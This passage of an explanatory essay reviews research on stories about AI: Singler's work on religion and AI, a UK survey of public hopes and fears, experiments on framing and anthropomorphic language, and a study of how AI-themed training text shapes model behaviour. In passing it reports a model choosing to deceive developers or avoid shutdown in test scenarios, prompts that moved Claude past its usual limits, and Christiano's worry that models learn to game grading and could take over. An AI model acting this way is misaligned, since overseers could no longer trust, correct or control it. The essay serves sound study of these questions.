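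Sometimes she goes beyond agnosticism. Singler and Eiviler write that anthropologists are trained not to offer normative statements, but they also say that the 2023 "pause letter" embodied "criti-hype", the historian Lee Vinsel's word for criticism that accepts a technology's inflated promises and so adds to the hype. Knowing that the letter's warnings were inflated would require a view about how dangerous AI is, and they do not argue for one.

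They also confuse two documents. The pause letter of March 2023 asked laboratories to stop training their most powerful systems for six months. The sentence they quote about the risk of extinction comes from a separate statement that the Center for AI Safety published that May.

Singler's own worries are mostly about harms that are already happening. In *Identities, AI, Religion and Hope*, she places herself between the "Doomers", who fear an AI apocalypse, and the "Boomers", who want faster development, and says her position shifts with the issue. She objects to AI's environmental costs, its reliance on workers in poorer countries and language models built on authors' work without their consent. She feels closest to the Doomers when she considers how machine-written text, which she compares to bindweed in a garden, may choke human knowledge.

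### New gods

Singler's textbook *Religion and AI: An Introduction* (2024) brings together her work on established religions and on implicit religion. The first half covers how religious people reject, adopt or adapt to AI, and the second covers subjects such as transhumanism and science fiction. That year she and Fraser Watts also published *The Cambridge Companion to Religion and AI*, with chapters on Hindu, Buddhist, Jewish, Christian and Islamic responses. They wanted to broaden a literature dominated by Christian theology, much as Global AI Narratives was meant to broaden the study of stories.

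The wider view also changes her account of apocalypticism. Singler told Farsight that Western futurism draws mainly on Protestant ideas about the end of the world. But the *Companion*'s chapter on Hinduism describes people who fit AI into a Hindu account, in which Kalki, the last incarnation of Vishnu, arrives at the end of the present age to restore the world. Some of them think AI might fill Kalki's role.

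In 2025 she wrote a chapter on AI and hope for *The Oxford Compendium of Hope*. She has most recently studied people who believe that a godlike AI is already here. Her 2026 chapter, "What is a God?", is about what she calls LLM-theisms, after large language models, the systems behind chatbots. In 2023 Matthew Watkins and Jessica Rumbelow found that certain rare strings of text made a language model produce uncanny replies. One string seemed to call up a dark "troll god", and another a goddess of light called Leilan. Watkins knew that the first string was probably the name of a cryptocurrency expert in the training data, but he still thought something transcendent was happening.

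Singler says a small community has formed around such gods, with AI-generated priestesses and professors who discuss Leilan's messages. She sent an anonymised essay by one of these professors to theologians she knew at Cambridge. One called it breathless and uncritical, and wondered whether AI had helped to write it. Singler worries that readers without theological training might mistake the confident tone for scholarship.

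She doubts that the gods themselves are very new. In August 2026 she told Brickell, in *Why AI Can't Escape Religion*, that they follow existing types of theism, even when believers claim a new revelation. This is partly because generative AI reassembles material that people have already written. She also argued that people who refuse to apply the word religion to their own discussions of AI miss a chance to reflect on themselves and to learn from very old conversations about the same questions.

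It is often unclear how literally people mean such language. Singler told Farsight that it falls on a spectrum between the metaphorical and the metaphysical, and gave the investor Peter Thiel's remarks about AI and the Antichrist as an example. It was also unclear how literally the Lyft driver in 2018 was speaking, but there is less doubt that the people who send her accounts of "spiritual artificial consciousnesses" every week mean them literally.

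Some users want their stories about AI to come true. In 2024 Singler and Murray Shanahan, who had taken part in the AI Narratives project's third workshop, wrote a paper on spiritual conversations with chatbots. They used prompts from online communities to move Anthropic's chatbot Claude outside its usual limits. Singler and Eiviler explain that people in these communities believe in "hyperstition", the idea that believing some things helps to make them true. These users talk to the kindly AI they hope for as if it already existed, to help bring it about. The AI Narratives team wanted better stories because it thought stories influence the technology, and these users are deliberately trying to use that influence.

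## Do stories about AI change what people believe and do?

The AI Narratives team and the users who hope that talking about a kindly AI will bring one into existence both assume that stories about AI change what happens. This claim is easy to confuse with two weaker ones, that certain stories are common and that people's hopes and fears match them. Both could be true even if the stories had no effect. People might worry about losing their jobs to machines even if they had never seen a film about it, and screenwriters may be picking up worries that their audiences already have.

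### Which stories are common

The evidence is best on what the stories contain, because a researcher can count stories without knowing what their audiences think. Gabriel Recchia had found from film subtitles that control is a recurring theme in films about AI, and he returned to the subject in the last chapter of the project's book. According to Henrickson, Recchia also compared how machines go wrong on screen and in reality. In films, circuits malfunction and robots rebel, whereas real systems carry out their instructions in ways nobody wanted, for example by lobbing a pancake to keep it in the air as long as possible. Recchia thought that films were overlooking good plots as well as real risks.

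Peiro (2025) has since combined computational text analysis with closer interpretation of films about AI, and describes the films as polarised by place, period and gender. Such work is good evidence about what is on screen, but subtitles leave out the images and can't show what viewers believed afterwards.

Arguments about policy can work as stories too. The University of Stuttgart's *What are the dominant narratives about generative AI?* (2024) summarises an article in which Fabrizio Gilardi and colleagues identified four narratives. These are that AI may escape human control, that it should advance quickly because it will solve global problems, that it is already doing harm through things like deepfakes, and that it needs rules that cover both present and future dangers.

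Scholars who study the future of AI mostly share the project's view of popular stories about AI. In interviews in the summer of 2020, 25 of them described these stories as polarised between threats and miracle solutions, and many thought the stories distracted people from what the technology was really doing. The scholars' views are informed opinion about the public, but the interviewers did not speak to the public.

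### What the British public thought

For their "Scary Robots" paper, Cave and colleagues surveyed 1,078 members of a market research panel online and weighted the answers to represent the UK population. People who had never heard of AI, or weren't sure, skipped the main questions. The rest saw eight claims in random order, one for each of Cave and Dihal's four hopes and four fears. They said whether they had come across each claim in the media or in conversation, then rated it on two ten-point scales, from concerned to excited and from unlikely to likely. The table counts only scores in the top three or bottom three points of each scale.

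| Claim about what AI might do | Had heard it | Excited | Concerned | Likely | Unlikely |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Make daily life easier (ease) | 53% | 29% | 13% | 48% | 5% |
| Let people live forever (immortality) | 19% | 25% | 21% | 19% | 28% |
| Become the perfect friend (gratification) | 16% | 11% | 30% | 18% | 26% |
| Strengthen the military (dominance) | 30% | 17% | 34% | 42% | 7% |
| Replace the need for humans (obsolescence) | 55% | 8% | 51% | 35% | 12% |
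| Make people prefer AI company (alienation) | 20% | 8% | 51% | 18% | 25% |
| Make computers more powerful than people (uprising) | 44% | 7% | 45% | 30% | 16% |
| Make people more machine than human (inhumanity) | 13% | 8% | 38% | 12% | 30% |

Ease and immortality were the only hopes that excited more people than they worried. The idea of AI as a perfect friend, "there to listen whenever we need", worried almost three times as many people as it excited. Cave and colleagues took this as support for the idea that each hope contains its own fear, since people seemed to see the downside of claims that mentioned only benefits.

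The public's fears therefore broadly resemble the popular stories, but the match is loose. The uprising claim doesn't mention machines rebelling, so a person could agree with it without thinking of anything like *The Terminator*. Far more people had heard that AI might replace the need for humans than that people might come to prefer its company, yet 51% were concerned about each. If hearing a story were the main cause of worry, the less familiar claim should have worried fewer people. The two claims overlapped, though, because the obsolescence claim mentioned relationships and socialising as well as jobs, through an oversight.

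Of the 622 people who described AI in their own words, a quarter mentioned robots, but only 14 mentioned fiction. The film *A.I. Artificial Intelligence* came up six times and *The Terminator* twice. This doesn't rule out that fiction influenced them, since people can pick up an image of AI and forget where they saw it.

The differences between groups give mixed evidence for the influence of stories. More men than women had heard the uprising claim (48% against 39%), which Cave and colleagues suggest is because science fiction has long been aimed at boys. But people with less education and lower incomes were less likely to have heard it than better-off people (39% against 47%). This surprised the researchers, because tabloid newspapers often illustrate AI news with pictures of the Terminator. They did not ask where people had got their ideas, and even if they had, a survey taken at one time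 could not have shown whether stories were the cause.

### What AI researchers read

Stories could also matter by influencing the small number of people who build AI. Singler went further in the University of Cambridge feature on the project, saying that most AI narratives are written by and for young white men, and "that directly influences AI researchers and the research they do".

The main evidence from the Leverhulme Centre is *What AI researchers read*, a pilot study by Sarah Dillon and Jennifer Schaffer-Goddard. They interviewed twenty AI researchers in the UK about their leisure reading and found six areas in which literature played a part: research focus, career choice, community formation, communication with others, ethical thinking, and ideas about future societies.

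Some researchers named specific influences. One said Isaac Asimov's robot stories were a key reason for wanting to work on cognitive robotics. Another said William Gibson's novel *Neuromancer* made his team think about a cooler interface, though it did not give them their research ideas. A researcher in affective computing, which deals with human emotion, credited Agatha Christie with improving her understanding of how people behave.

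There is less evidence for the popular idea that scientists build what novelists invent. Dillon (2022) wrote in *Tell me what you read (or watch) and I will tell you* that claims of direct influence are very rare and often turn out to be apocryphal. Arthur C. Clarke, for instance, proposed the communications satellite in a letter to a magazine, not a story. However, his fictional space elevator did inspire the AI pioneer Marvin Minsky to spend six months trying, unsuccessfully, to design one.

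These interviews are good evidence that some researchers think fiction affected them, but much weaker evidence of what would have happened without it. Someone who enjoys Asimov at twelve may already have the interests that lead to a career in robotics, and people tend to make their life stories neater in hindsight. Twenty volunteers also can't show how common such influence is, which is why Dillon called for larger studies.

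The interviews give some support to what Singler claims about authorship, suggesting that the stories researchers share may be mostly by white British and American men. One major AI research centre in the UK had named two communal areas after Asimov and Iain M. Banks, and a researcher there took this as a sign that she ought to read them. Dillon worried that such shared tastes might make some people feel welcome in the field and keep others out. Stories could affect who does the research in this way even if no novel ever changed an experiment.

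### Experiments with headlines, articles and films

Experiments are better at showing cause because researchers randomly assign what people read. In *Existential risk narratives about AI do not distract from its immediate harms*, Hoes and Gilardi (2025) tested one of the main concerns raised in the 2018 report, that fear of a machine takeover draws attention away from problems such as biased algorithms. They ran three experiments in 2024 with 10,800 people in the United States and Britain. Some participants saw five headlines, with opening text, about AI as a threat to humanity's survival. Others saw headlines about present harms or about benefits, and a control group saw none.

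In two of the experiments, people who saw the headlines about catastrophe rated AI's capacity to cause one about a quarter of a point higher on a five-point scale. But they did not become consistently less worried about present harms, which people in every group thought more likely than catastrophe. The strongest sign that the headlines distracted people from present harms came in the second experiment, where those who read them rated the impact of such harms 0.42 points lower on a ten-point scale. That result was borderline after correction for the number of tests, and it did not recur in the larger third experiment.

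This counts against the idea that people have a fixed amount of worry and that killer robots use it up. It doesn't fully refute the team's argument, which was about public debate as well as private opinion. Newspapers have limited space and parliaments have limited time, so one subject can crowd out another even if readers can worry about both.

A second experiment bears on the project's complaint that stories portray machines as too human. In *Does Anthropomorphic Language Impact Public Perceptions of AI?*, Hou, Hao and colleagues (2026) gave American readers seven or eight pages of articles about either language models or recommendation systems. Half the readers got a version with humanlike wording, which said, for example, that nobody understands how the models "think and make the decisions they do", while the other half read that nobody understands "the mechanisms behind them". The wording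 made almost no difference. When the researchers pooled the results for both technologies, the evidence favoured no effect on twelve of thirteen measures, including fear of losing control and views on who is responsible when AI does harm, and was inconclusive on the other.

Another 97 people read articles warning of disaster, and their opinion of AI's effect on society did fall. The data were about 147,000 times more probable if opinions had shifted than if they had not. Readers also had less faith in safety testing, but some of that change may be because the questions about testing were different before and after the reading. It was unclear whether their views on humans losing control of AI had changed, which is odd given that the articles warned of disaster.

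So what a text says about AI seems to matter more than whether it uses humanlike words. But the experiment changed only a few phrases, a weaker exposure than the AI Narratives team had in mind. Participants didn't see a robot or watch a film like *Ex Machina*, and a single session can't reproduce a lifetime of films.

Whole films can affect viewers, but maybe not in the way the team feared. In one experiment, people who watched a full-length film with a humanoid robot in a main role had a clearer idea of such robots afterwards than people who watched another film. This was indirectly linked to more willingness to buy or use one, and the results held two weeks later. In a US survey of 1,015 adults in February 2024, people who watched more science fiction were also more supportive of technology for uploading human minds to computers, although some of the genre's stories about it are very grim.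 The survey can't show whether the viewing or the enthusiasm came first. Pintér (2026) reviewed the research on science fiction about AI and robots and concluded that its effect on the public is complex and depends strongly on context.

Changing people's opinions does not necessarily change what they do. The Centre for Future Generations' *From catastrophic to concrete* argues that warnings of extinction have not produced sustained public action, and that people become more concerned when they hear about harms closer to their own lives, such as lost jobs. None of the experiments tested whether stories affect laws or research budgets, where some of the most serious consequences would occur, according to the 2018 report.

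### Stories in training data

Stories can now influence AI more directly, because language models learn from human writing, including writing about AI. In the University of Cambridge feature, Dillon hoped that more diverse stories would feed into the data behind actual systems. Tice, Radmard and colleagues (2026), in *Alignment Pretraining*, tested whether text about AI affects how a model behaves. They trained small language models from scratch and gave them scenarios with two options, one of which was misaligned, meaning that the AI would do something like deceive its developers or avoid being shut down. A model trained on ordinary web text chose the misaligned option 45% of the time. Removing most discussion of AI from the training text, including stories about villains like HAL 9000, reduced this to 31%. Adding documents about badly behaved AIs raised it to 51%, while adding documents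 about well-behaved ones cut it to 9%. The good examples also helped on subjects the added documents did not cover, and most of their benefit survived the later training that turns a model into an assistant. The harm from the bad examples neither extended to those subjects nor survived that training. The documents included research papers and news reports as well as science fiction, so the experiment can't isolate the effect of fiction, and the models were far weaker than the best current ones. Still, this is the clearest demonstration so far that accounts of AI can change how AI behaves. A group called Hyperstition supplied stories for some of the experiments, which gave a practical form to the idea that believing in a kindly AI might help to create one, except that the stories work as training data and nobody has to believe them.

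### How far away was the technology?

The AI Narratives team called popular hopes and fears exaggerated partly because it expected the technology to take decades or centuries, if it came at all. Progress since then has made this hard to defend.

Mazeika and colleagues gave AI agents real freelance projects in *Remote Labor Index* (October 2025) and counted how often the result was at least as good as a human professional's. The best agent scored 2.5%. Anthropic reported a score of 41.3% in *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (November 2026). The index covers only remote work, but a sixteenfold rise in about a year does not suggest a timescale of centuries.

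Some specialists now share the fear that the team regarded as a distraction. Paul Christiano, a pioneer of training AI with human feedback, said in November 2026 that he saw "a high risk of an AI takeover within the next three years" (*'Sock puppets'*, Forbes Australia, November 2026). His forecast may be wrong, but it is very unlikely to come from ignorance of how AI works.

His reasons are also quite unlike a film plot. He worries that training rewards models for high scores instead of for helping people, and that the models are learning to game the grading. This is closer to Recchia's pancake than to Skynet. Films may have been badly wrong about how people could lose control of AI, but less wrong to suggest that it could happen.

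The team's advice to begin with the Terminator and explain why it is implausible therefore needs revising. Researchers can still say that a muscular robot with a gun is a poor guide to the danger, but they can no longer treat loss of control as obviously far-fetched. The team's concern that policymakers would waste time on dangers that never arrive is weaker for the same reason. Its warning about hype is somewhat weaker too, though companies can oversell a capable product as easily as a poor one.

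Other scholars shared the team's view. Almost all of the 25 interviewed in 2020 thought that superintelligence belonged in fiction. But in the "Scary Robots" survey, nearly twice as many people thought it likely that computers would become more powerful than humans as thought it unlikely. This gap is a reason to be careful about calling a popular fear distorted because most experts disagree with it, though it doesn't show that the public understood AI better. Cave and colleagues recognised the difficulty, noting that what counts as extreme depends on one's standpoint and that experts differ widely.

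Other parts of the 2018 report did not depend on a forecast. The humanoid robot is still as misleading a picture of AI as it was then, because the agents that complete freelance projects have no bodies. Stories that cast men as the inventors and women as the inventions are still objectionable. The complaint about narrow authorship also still applies, and it matters more if AI is about to change most people's lives. In the "Scary Robots" survey, 62% of people disagreed that they could influence how AI develops. Some blamed companies or governments, and one replied, "Who is going to ask me?"
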